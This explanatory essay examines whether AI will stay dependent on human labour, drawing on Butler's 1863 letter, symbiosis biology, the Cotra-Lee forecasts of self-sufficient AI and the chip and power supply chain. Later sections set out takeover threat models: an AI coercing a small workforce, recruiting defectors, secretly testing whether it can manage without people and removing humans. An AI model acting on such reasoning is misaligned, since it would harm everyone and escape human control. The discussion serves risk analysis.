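# Long-run human–AI symbiosis: human survival as dependents of AI, and AI's path to self-sufficiency

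## What it means for humans and AI to depend on each other

Artificial intelligence depends on human work. People build and repair the power stations that supply data centres, dig the quartz that goes into chips, and replace machines when they break. Nineteenth-century steam engines needed the same sort of work. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, appeared in the Христchurch newspaper the Press on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy on earth and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because machines depend on people as much as people depend on the lower animals.

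Butler argued that machines cannot eat people as people eat sheep, so dead humans are of little use to them. They need living ones to fuel and repair them, build new machines and salvage parts from old ones. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped at the same moment, he wrote, the loss of human life would be fearful. He thought the machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind ceased to exist.

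Butler's letter is inconsistent on this point. He first says that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands. A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, since people have every interest in supplying them, and he notes that machinery already makes machinery. By the end he wants every machine destroyed. It is hard to say how much of this he meant. When The Press reprinted the letter in 1935, it described it as the first appearance of ideas that Butler developed in the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. In the preface to *Erewhon*, Butler regretted that some reviewers had taken those chapters for an attack on Darwin's theory.

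The conjecture makes two claims, and either could be wrong. The first is that machines will continue to need people. The second is that those who need you will treat you well because it is in their interest. Butler supported the second claim with the example of farm animals, which required him to maintain that meat-eating had added more to their happiness than it had taken away. Readers who doubt this about farm animals also have reason to doubt that machines would treat people well because they needed them.

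The computer scientist David Duvenaud makes a more guarded version of the claim, about governments, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects that need to weaken. But being needed cannot be enough to ensure good treatment, since plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud also argues that freedom and private property turned out to be the most effective way to produce growth. Where coercion produces more growth, a state that needs its people might still treat them much worse.

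### Who gains, and who could live alone

Biologists' terms for such relations separate two things that Butler treated as one. The German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis in the late 1870s as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms. In everyday use the word suggests harmony, and some biologists once reserved it for partnerships that benefit both sides. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, current textbooks have almost entirely dropped that restriction.

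Biologists usually classify symbioses by which partners gain. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard terms, which are based on each partner's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing). In mutualism, both partners gain. For example, rhizobia, bacteria that live with legumes, fix nitrogen for the plant, which feeds them in return. In parasitism, one partner gains and the other loses, as when cholera bacteria infect a person.

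In commensalism, one partner gains and the other is unaffected. Nineteenth-century doctors applied the word to human gut bacteria, which they thought lived harmlessly off their host's food. Bosch and colleagues regard this as a misuse, because researchers have since found that resident microbes contribute a great deal to their hosts' health. A partner may seem unaffected only because researchers have not studied the relationship closely.

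Symbionts also differ in whether they need their partners. An obligate symbiont cannot complete its life cycle without its partner, while a facultative one can. Cholera bacteria are facultative because they can reproduce outside a host, and so are rhizobia, which have a free-living stage. The glossary in *Endosymbiosis* gives the example of obligate bacteria that live inside the cells of certain insects, supply them with nutrients, and cannot survive anywhere else. Sometimes the insect cannot survive without the bacteria either.

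Dependence is sometimes one-sided. Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, point out that parasites may need hosts that would do better without them. This is a problem for Butler, because an obligate parasite depends completely on its host and still harms it, so dependence alone does not produce kindness. A machine able to reason about its own interests might look after what it needed, as farmers look after soil, though farmers have also ruined a lot of soil. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, open with Butler's sentence and examine it with a formal model of natural selection.

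The American computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider made symbiosis a familiar idea among computer scientists. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food. Licklider hoped people and computers would form a similarly close partnership in thinking, with people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he expected the partnership to last until then, perhaps fifteen years, though he allowed that it could be ten or five hundred.

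### AI that could carry on without people

Butler's forecast would fail once machines acquired what he called reproductive organs. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines that point in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Like Butler, Cotra uses the disappearance of humanity as a thought experiment to measure dependence.

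The words "keep making" and "indefinitely" matter because they rule out a data centre that ran unattended for only a month, and one that robots kept in repair for a century but could never enlarge. At first, the AIs might fit more copies on the same hardware by shrinking themselves, but Cotra expects such savings to run out. Robots would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power plants. Later, the AIs would also need to find substitutes for materials that had run short and cope with the heat and pollution from their factories. The AI production stack is this whole system, from the mines to the data centres, including the work done in each.

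Capable software alone does not meet the definition. Suppose an AI could operate every power plant through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants because nobody has handed the job over. If those people vanished, the AI might not be able to build and deploy its robots before the grid failed. The same software would meet the definition if the robots were already at work. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after they become able to, and she wants a milestone that makes her disagreement with people who expect otherwise visible.

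"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is a looser idea. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"; Wikipedia's definition refers to virtually all cognitive tasks. Commentators have already argued over whether existing systems qualify. The writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less did, and Cotra disagreed, but neither thought that Claude could obtain its own raw materials. Because OpenAI's definition says "most", an AI could meet it by outperforming people in ninety-nine jobs out of a hundred and still depend on them if the hundredth was keeping the grid running. Cotra considers a working definition of AGI from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, closer to her own milestone, but hers also requires that the machines actually be in place.

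Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every task, is also defined by ability, so a superintelligent system could still depend on people. In Cotra and Lee's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre that still direct humans in laboratory work. Such systems might escape that dependence quickly.

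A ruler can have power over people and still depend on them, as kings have always depended on farmers. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, describes a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. He hopes people would refuse, but he thinks such a society would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

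Cotra asked whether a few thousand people, alongside millions of robots, might be enough to sustain such an AI. Lee thought the number far larger, perhaps tens of millions, because the leftover jobs are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. They differ as widely on when AI could do without people altogether. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. The number of people needed matters for Butler's conjecture, because an AI that needed only a few thousand labourers would have a reason to keep them alive that did not apply to the other eight billion people.

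AI that could manage without people might still have a use for them. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by the output an industry would lose. Farming today would lose 100 per cent of its output without people, since the tractors would stand idle, and by her estimate well over 90 per cent without machines. The two losses need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. We therefore can't infer how much one side needs the other from how much the other needs it.

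From these two losses she defines three thresholds, which an industry would cross in turn as AI improved:

- **Adequacy:** machines working alone first produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in a computer's way.

A barely self-sufficient AI population would be near adequacy in AI production, and Cotra puts supremacy well beyond that. Between those points, AI could survive without people but would still grow faster with their help. Butler's argument from survival would no longer apply, but people could still sell their work. At supremacy, that work would no longer be worth the effort of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

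### Four cases

Two questions roughly classify how humans and AI depend on each other: whether AI could keep reproducing without people, and whether people could keep themselves alive without AI.

| | People do not need AI | People need AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI needs people** | Today's world: people make the chips and run the grid, and could feed themselves if every AI model stopped | Mutual dependence: AI manages farms and power grids that people have forgotten how to manage, while people still do the mining and repairs |
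| **AI does not need people** | Separate populations: self-sufficient AI exists beside communities that have kept their own farms, power stations and skills | Dependent humans: automated industry supplies food, power and medicine to people who could not produce them, and needs nothing in return |

Placing today's world in the first cell requires distinguishing AI from other machinery, which people have depended on since before Butler's time. Few cities could feed their residents without engines. If every AI model stopped tonight, much software would fail and many firms would be in trouble. But farmers and grid engineers worked without these systems a few years ago and could do so again, as long as enough of them remember how.

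The grid's cells are also less separate than they appear. Nguyen and colleagues treat independence as a continuum, and even a single pair of species can occupy several points on it. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism, and the green alga *Chlorella* that lives with it. In some pairings the partners could live apart, and in others each needed the other.

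People could likewise reach the fourth cell in more than one way. They might come to rely on AI while it still relied on them, which would give them time to settle terms while they had bargaining power. Or AI might become self-sufficient first, and people might then let their own farms and workshops go because the automated supply was cheaper. In that case, they would have little left to bargain with when they gave up their independence. Neither outcome is inevitable. In the mathematical model that Nguyen and colleagues built, symbionts gave up independent reproduction entirely only when the benefits of living with a host were high enough, and under many conditions they kept it. This result counts against the idea that a useful partner always becomes indispensable, though it is not a forecast for people, who, unlike microbes, can sign contracts and lobby governments.

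In the fourth cell, people are dependents who cannot survive without support or surplus from another party, and Butler's reason for expecting kindness no longer applies. They might still live by owning land or shares in automated industry, drawing a pension from taxes on it, or doing jobs that someone would still pay for. All of these would require laws that still bound whoever controlled the machines.

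Humans might also live on what an AI left over, much as doctors once believed gut bacteria lived on the food of a host that never noticed them. This could happen even if the AI's goals neither favored nor opposed human welfare. Whether enough food, land and clean air remained would depend on how much the AI's industry used and spoiled.

Or AI might keep people deliberately, because its goals included their survival or welfare. Butler's comparison to horses and dogs fits this possibility better than it fits his own argument, since many owners keep feeding a horse that has stopped working.

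## Ten years or fifty: two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

On 5 January 2026, Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. As an example, she wrote that if a plague killed all humans in the first quarter of 2036, the AI population could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. Nine days later, in a list of predictions on Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5 per cent.

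After Lee argued with Cotra on Twitter about the ten-year forecast, the magazine Asterisk arranged a conversation between them, with Clara Collier asking the questions. Lee found it hard to put numbers on his view, but he said 20 years was the earliest date for self-sufficient AI that sounded plausible to him. He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by then and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening. The table leaves a cell blank where the forecaster gave no view.

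| Self-sufficient AI by | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2.5% | |
| 2031 (five years) | Possible, no figure | |
| 2036 (ten years) | More than 50% | |
| 2046 (20 years) | | Less than 10% |
| 2076 (50 years) | | 50% (his median) |
| Never | | 10–20% |

The chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. Lee's figure for 2036 must therefore also be under 10 per cent, and Cotra's for 2046 must be over 50, so Cotra's probability is at least five times Lee's at both dates. Both forecasts are personal judgements. Lee called his a strong intuition, formed by years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

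### Cotra's reasons and Lee's objections

Cotra expects AI to master thinking before physical work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably beat the best human expert at any task that can be done remotely on a computer. Human workers could then build robots for those systems to operate. Within a year or two, she thought, the AI might be running enough machinery to make its own chips, do repairs and gather raw materials.

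She bases that short interval on how AI has picked up skills so far. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. AI then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, because companies trained models on a very broad range of material. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Self-driving cars are already more general than factory robots, though they can still only drive. She also suspects that poor software is the main reason today's humanoid robots are of little use. If so, better AI would make existing robot bodies useful.

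Lee accepts part of this. He had said on Twitter that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robot bodies to operate, or that they would be good enough. He would allow another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Companies now make about 10,000 humanoids a year, by Cotra's estimate. If output doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would reach ten million after ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth. This supports his view, though nobody knows how many robots an AI population would need.

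Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robots, which he went to see at George Mason University six years before the conversation. They carried lunch along the pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects some mixture of unreliable machines, the cost of people to maintain them, and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars followed a similar course. Ten years ago their software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. The software now works, but the company still has to build up its fleet and win regulators' approval, which will take years.

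These are fair warnings about robots in general, but both companies sell consumers cheap services on public streets. Cotra's forecast concerns the AI industry, where profits are larger and regulation is lighter. She is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. By then, she argues, companies would already be using earlier AI systems throughout the supply chain and could quickly swap in the new ones. She calls the question an open research problem. Her description fits software companies and chip designers better than mines and power stations, which AI also needs and which regulators watch.

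Other writers expect AI to spread more slowly, though they are writing about the economy as a whole. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a median of four years for the step from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs to AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He expects human-level AI to take longer to spread through the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks that OpenAI collected from a wide range of jobs. Models soon matched industry experts on it, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption might explain this, but Epoch thinks the benchmark leaves out much of what workers do. If Epoch is right, the models still lack abilities that Cotra assumes in estimating a "couple of years".

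#### Whether full automation would pay

Cotra's expectation that companies will race to automate their own supply chains depends on this being profitable. If a supplier was too slow, an AI company could take over that stage of production itself. Lee was not sure it would be profitable. Replacing the workers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would save several thousand salaries, but he questioned whether the factories would run dramatically faster. He guessed that machines already do most of the routine work, and that the remaining workers fix things and have expertise that nobody has written down.

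Cotra replied that the gain would come mainly from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained people keeps holding back plans to make chips in America. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wondered whether the shortage was of manual labor, which robots could relieve, or of expertise, which they might not.

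Collier then asked about everything further up the chain. Chip factories are an obvious target for automation, but they depend on thousands of other products, whose makers may have little reason to automate. Cotra's answer was "a heavy dose of general-purpose robotics". A valve maker, for example, would not need its own automation project if it could buy a robot that learned the job. This answer depends heavily on robots that do not yet exist. Without them, firms seeking profit could automate the most valuable links of the chain and leave people working in the rest.

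Lee thinks that is the likely result even where automation pays. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and can do 90 per cent of the work, as long as someone sets the box of parts beside it. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand. A firm that wants the cheapest mixture of people and machines has no reason to get rid of the last person. I think this is his hardest objection for Cotra to answer, because it would hold even if AI improved as fast as she expects. In her favour, the more machinery stands idle when a single worker is missing, the more a firm gains by automating that worker's task.

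#### Machines that grow

AI might also become self-sufficient without millions of robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces small, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post she described microscopic machines that replicate within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI that ran on them would not need a quartz mine or a chip factory. She did not estimate the probability of this route, but she thinks a very low estimate would be hard to justify.

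Lee drew the opposite lesson from biology. Nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, though some aircraft are more sophisticated than birds in some respects. No factory can make a part that heals the way a cut finger does. The human body might therefore keep an advantage at some tasks until engineers had an entirely different technology, which could take decades. Lee thought that enough smart AI would probably work something out eventually. Bacteria show that self-copying machines are physically possible. How soon an AI could design useful ones depends on what superintelligence could discover, and both forecasters have very little evidence about that.

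Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two camps talk to each other without converging, partly because each has a ready explanation for the other's mistake. People who expect slow change point out that enthusiasts made the same case for television and computers and were wrong. People who expect fast change complain that their opponents simply assume bottlenecks, and say that the bottlenecks their opponents name turn out to slow progress without stopping it. Cotra admitted that she leans towards the fast side and might not be giving a balanced account.

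### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Since full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, Cotra suggested an earlier one, in which an AI keeps itself running by directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. The workers would not need to know anything about making chips, because the AI would supply the knowledge. She first proposed a thousand people, which Lee thought far too few.

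He argued that the more bodies an AI needs, the better its robots have to be. If it needed only a thousand bodies, it could do without people, since it could use flimsy robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing them. A large economy couldn't be run that way. He didn't think adding millions of robots, with a few thousand people to do the work the robots couldn't, would be enough either, because that work is scattered all over the world.

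A rough calculation shows why they disagree. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI. If the number is 30 million and robots take over 99 per cent of their hours, the remaining work would fill the time of 300,000 people. To get down to 3,000, robots would have to do 99.99 per cent, and Waymo's experience suggests that going from 99 to 99.99 takes a long time. Even then, 3,000 would be enough only if the leftover hours could be combined into full-time jobs. Lee denies that they can be, because a worker at a mine in Chile can't spend the afternoon working on a telephone pole in Ohio. And if the industry became a hundred times larger, 1 per cent of the work would again occupy 30 million people.

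Lee was unsure of his figure, and at one point said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His usual answer, tens of millions, is about the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs today. On these estimates, having AI direct the work would change which people could do it much more than how many were needed.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production stack, count the people it needs, and track that number as it shrinks. She thinks the number matters a great deal for judging the risk of an AI takeover, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might be able to coerce them or find willing defectors. Tens of millions of people would be much harder to recruit and control.

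Cotra and Lee mostly agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years: how many humanoid robots are made, what they cost, how easily they can be repaired and how good their hands are. Lee said that a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would count against his forecast even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. They would disagree about a boom in robots that were mostly specialised rather than humanoid. Cotra would count it as progress because machines would be doing more of the work of making AI, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping an essential role.

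### What other forecasters have put dates on

Few people have published a date for anything as demanding as self-sufficiency. The nearest forecasts use parity, which Cotra's scheme on Planned Obsolescence defines as the point at which losing its AI would hurt an industry more than losing its people. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates when AI will reach parity in AI research and, separately, in all the work of maintaining and improving the AI production stack and winning wars. The second category includes mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing. Greenblatt also reports Cotra's median forecasts for the two thresholds closest to his.

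*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The update forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Covers physical production? |
|---|---|---|---|
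| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | No |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | No |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | No |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | No |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | Yes |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 | Yes |

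Since bare self-sufficiency comes before parity in AI production, Cotra's median for it should fall no later than mid-2032, well inside the ten years she gave in January. In the Asterisk conversation, however, she spoke of a "10-year 50% forecast". Greenblatt's date of late 2034 is also within her ten years and far from Lee's fifty. It supports her forecast, but not quite independently, because he and Cotra use each other's concepts and follow each other's work. Greenblatt also says that his views are unstable and that he moved towards later dates in the week before he wrote. His forecasts mostly leave out the possibility that governments act aggressively to slow AI.

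Greenblatt warns against estimating the wait between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, so the later median moves out further than the typical wait would suggest. The roughly two and a half years between Cotra's dates for parity in research and parity in production are therefore not necessarily the wait she expects. Greenblatt's own medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about three and a half years apart, but if research parity arrived before 2035, he would expect the second milestone to follow in around one and three-quarter years.

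The automated coder is a much narrower event. An AI could write all of a company's software and still depend on people to mine quartz and replace electrical transformers. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but that too leaves out physical tasks. In a later 2026 update, it judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario, up from roughly 65 per cent in the first quarter. It added that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *AI 2027* came with a warning that much of it was guesswork.

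In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, Kokotajlo also describes a plan in which governments deliberately slow AI down. Even under this plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a low employment rate would not show that AI could do without people, because the 8 per cent still working might include everyone who keeps the power on.

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave an even chance by 2047. Asked when all occupations would become automatable, respondents gave an even chance by 2116. The 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding questions suggests that respondents had no settled view of what full automation involves. Lee's median of about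 2076 falls between the two dates. Both questions were about what would be possible, while Cotra's definition requires the machines to be in place.

In February 2026, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus predicted "weakly general" AI in February 2028 and "general" AI in July 2033. By 26 July, the site listed these dates as August 2028 and October 2032. Neither forecast covers whether machines could keep their own industry going.

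### AI that does AI research

Cotra expects AI research to be automated first and to speed up everything else. She thinks AI may already be close to making some slow progress in research without people. Parity with human researchers might follow a couple of years later, and within another year they would only get in the way. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips, from far less data than today's models need. Self-sufficiency would then mainly require building enough machines and putting the AI in charge of them. Lee could accept every step before that last one and keep his forecast, because he thinks building the machines is the slow part.

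The early steps have gone faster than Cotra expected. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives these time horizons: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she thought it would more likely be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

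The figure for Opus 4.6 was already uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. Cotra put more trust in a simple count of tasks solved. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

Greenblatt tried AI agents on much larger projects. On two software jobs that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with little help after an hour or two of guidance. The jobs were easy to check, so an agent could write tests, run them, and correct its mistakes until the program passed. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that the agents also succeeded because such projects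 split easily into small pieces, which a large team of agents can do without understanding the whole.

The agents did much worse on a difficult problem in AI research. Greenblatt estimates that they made as much progress as a strong human professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time making small adjustments and waiting for experiments to finish. He thinks this sort of judgement is improving much more slowly than AI's ability to carry out long tasks. Cotra also says AI still lacks research judgement and creativity. In March she put the chance that AI would fully automate its own research by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, the same as in January, though she could no longer point to a trend that ruled it out.

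## What AI systems need from people today

Most of the people who keep AI running do not work for an AI company. They include miners, furnace crews, electricians and lorry drivers.

### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The production of AI hardware starts with quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Furnace crews heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen. Chemical plants turn the crude silicon into a gas, purify the gas and turn it back into a solid. Wafer makers melt this silicon, slowly draw a single crystal out of the melt, and saw the crystal into thin discs. Computers control much of the drawing and sawing, but people blast and load the quartz, reline the furnaces, and work out why a crystal is flawed.

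The crucible also has to be very pure, or it would contaminate the melt. Much of the quartz pure enough for crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. A handful of companies make most of the world's wafers.

Chips and the equipment around them also need dozens of metals. Copper carries current in chips, data-centre cables, generators and transformers. Some large mines already use driverless trucks, but mechanics still have to repair them, and crews have to move the crushers and conveyors as the pit grows. Refining can be concentrated in fewer countries than mining. China, for example, produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some power electronics.

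A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a wafer. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it, then etches material away or adds more where the pattern allows. It repeats this cycle dozens of times until billions of transistors and their wiring are in place. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print chips with it. ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers and stations engineers at customers' factories to install and service the machines.

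In a modern chip factory, overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next, and people rarely touch a wafer. The staff mostly do the work that the machines can't. After fabrication, packaging plants join the processor to stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The research group AI Impacts describes the supply chain for the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) as one of the most complicated ever created. Each step has only a few important firms, scattered across the world. With so few firms, an AI trying to become self-sufficient would have fewer factories to automate, but if one factory stopped, there might be no other supplier.

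Assembly workers fit the chips into servers and the servers into racks, and connect many of the cables and coolant pipes by hand. Electricians, pipefitters and steelworkers construct the data center. Once it is open, a fairly small crew can maintain it, because software monitors temperatures, detects failed chips and moves their work to others. The crew replaces failed parts. It also changes filters, treats the cooling water and repairs pumps, since a chip that draws hundreds of watts overheats quickly when the coolant stops.

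The power supply also depends on people. Computers already balance the grid from second to second, while operators in a control room watch for trouble. Other workers drive coal trains, refuel nuclear reactors every 18 to 24 months, and service the compressors that push gas through pipelines. Line crews repair cables after storms. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order and wind the coils partly by hand, so a replacement can take years to arrive.

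Automation has gone furthest where a machine repeats the same operation in the same place. Most of the remaining work is repair, construction and finding faults, which vary from job to job. A small workforce is therefore poor evidence that a plant could do without people. For example, a data centre with thirty technicians might run normally for days after they left, until a pump failed.

### If everyone vanished

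Cotra defines AI self-sufficiency by what would happen to AI if every person died. AI Impacts starts from a similar scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that this describes how people could lose but doesn't show that the AI would win, since both sides could lose.

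Suppose first that everyone vanished today and no robot could take over their work. Automatic controls would go on matching electricity supply to demand, so power stations wouldn't all stop at once. Then a fault would trip one plant, or the coal in its hoppers would run out, and nobody would restart it. Each loss would put more strain on the rest. Guesses in online discussions about how long the grid would last range from a few days to several months. The lower end seems more likely for large grids that depend on fuel deliveries and constant small repairs, while a hydroelectric plant supplying a few nearby users might run much longer. Nuclear reactors normally shut themselves down when the grid around them fails, which limits how much they would help.

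When the grid failed, batteries would power a data centre for some minutes while its diesel generators started. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or two. Once it ran out, the chips would stop, though most would still work if the power came back.

Making new chips would be much harder to resume, because a factory that loses power can lose many of the wafers in its machines, and its air and water purifiers stop. The table gives rough estimates for both activities. Only the five to seven years for GPUs comes from AI Impacts, and the panel lifetime is a common design figure.

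| Time since people vanished | Running existing chips | Making new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Backup power carries many data centres through the first blackouts, then runs out | Factories stop and lose much of their work in progress |
| Weeks to months | A few sites with their own solar or hydroelectric supply might continue | Dust and damp get into clean rooms, and some chemicals spoil |
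| Years | GPUs in constant use reach the end of their life after about 5–7 years; pumps and batteries may fail sooner | Idle machines corrode, and nobody makes spare parts |
| Decades | Solar panels pass their design life of 25–30 years; some chips kept in storage may still work | Chip-making would have to start again from damaged equipment and written records |

Some people think an AI could survive this, and they dispute the GPU figure. They expect chips to last for decades if an AI ran them cool, kept them free of dust and left most of them in storage. Data centre owners work their chips hard and have a reason to replace them with faster models long before they break. An AI that could get no new chips would treat the ones it had more carefully. How long they would then last is uncertain, because chips this dense have not been in use for long.

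The rate at which chips fail matters because better software could make up for some of the losses. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed every year, half would be gone in less than four years, and the AI would have to become 20 per cent more efficient each year to run the same number of copies. If half the chips took 20 years to fail, about 3.5 per cent a year would be enough. Cotra expects software savings to run out eventually, so the AI would still need new chips even at the slower rate of loss.

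The AI would also have to preserve its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Data centres keep much of their data on flash drives, which can lose it after a year or more without power. Disks and tape last longer, but something would have to find them and connect them to a working computer.

### Whether an AI could rebuild

Without people, today's AI would stop within days or weeks, and nothing would restart it. The dispute is about a more capable AI with at least a few robots.

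In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, AI Impacts argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that lost the people who run the grid and make GPUs would lose the system that keeps it running. The post allows that such an AI could perhaps work out how to do everything itself. But it would have to try before it could be confident of that, and until then its survival would depend on untested skills. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have fully capable hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

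The AI could test whether it can manage without people while they are still around. AI Impacts replies that people would notice such a test much more easily than a hidden motive, since it is hard to run a chip factory or an electric grid in secret. People might even ask for one, for example by having the AI design space probes that copy themselves, which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned what they know. But it would need the cooperation of people in many countries, which AI Impacts thinks would be much harder to get than that of a small, carefully chosen group.

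The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts that it might not have them. Such an AI might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize resources or remove people. AI Impacts adds that some humans kill others and themselves, so a self-destructive AI would still be dangerous.

A commenter on the post complained that it never looked at these problems from the AI's side and so missed obvious ways to reduce them. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many.

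Others have tried to answer that question online with a much smaller scenario. All humans are gone, and one AI remains, as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a solar-powered chip and controls two robots. The robots collect more solar panels and chips from houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. The AI can't make chips for a long time, but it can use the world's existing stock while it learns how.

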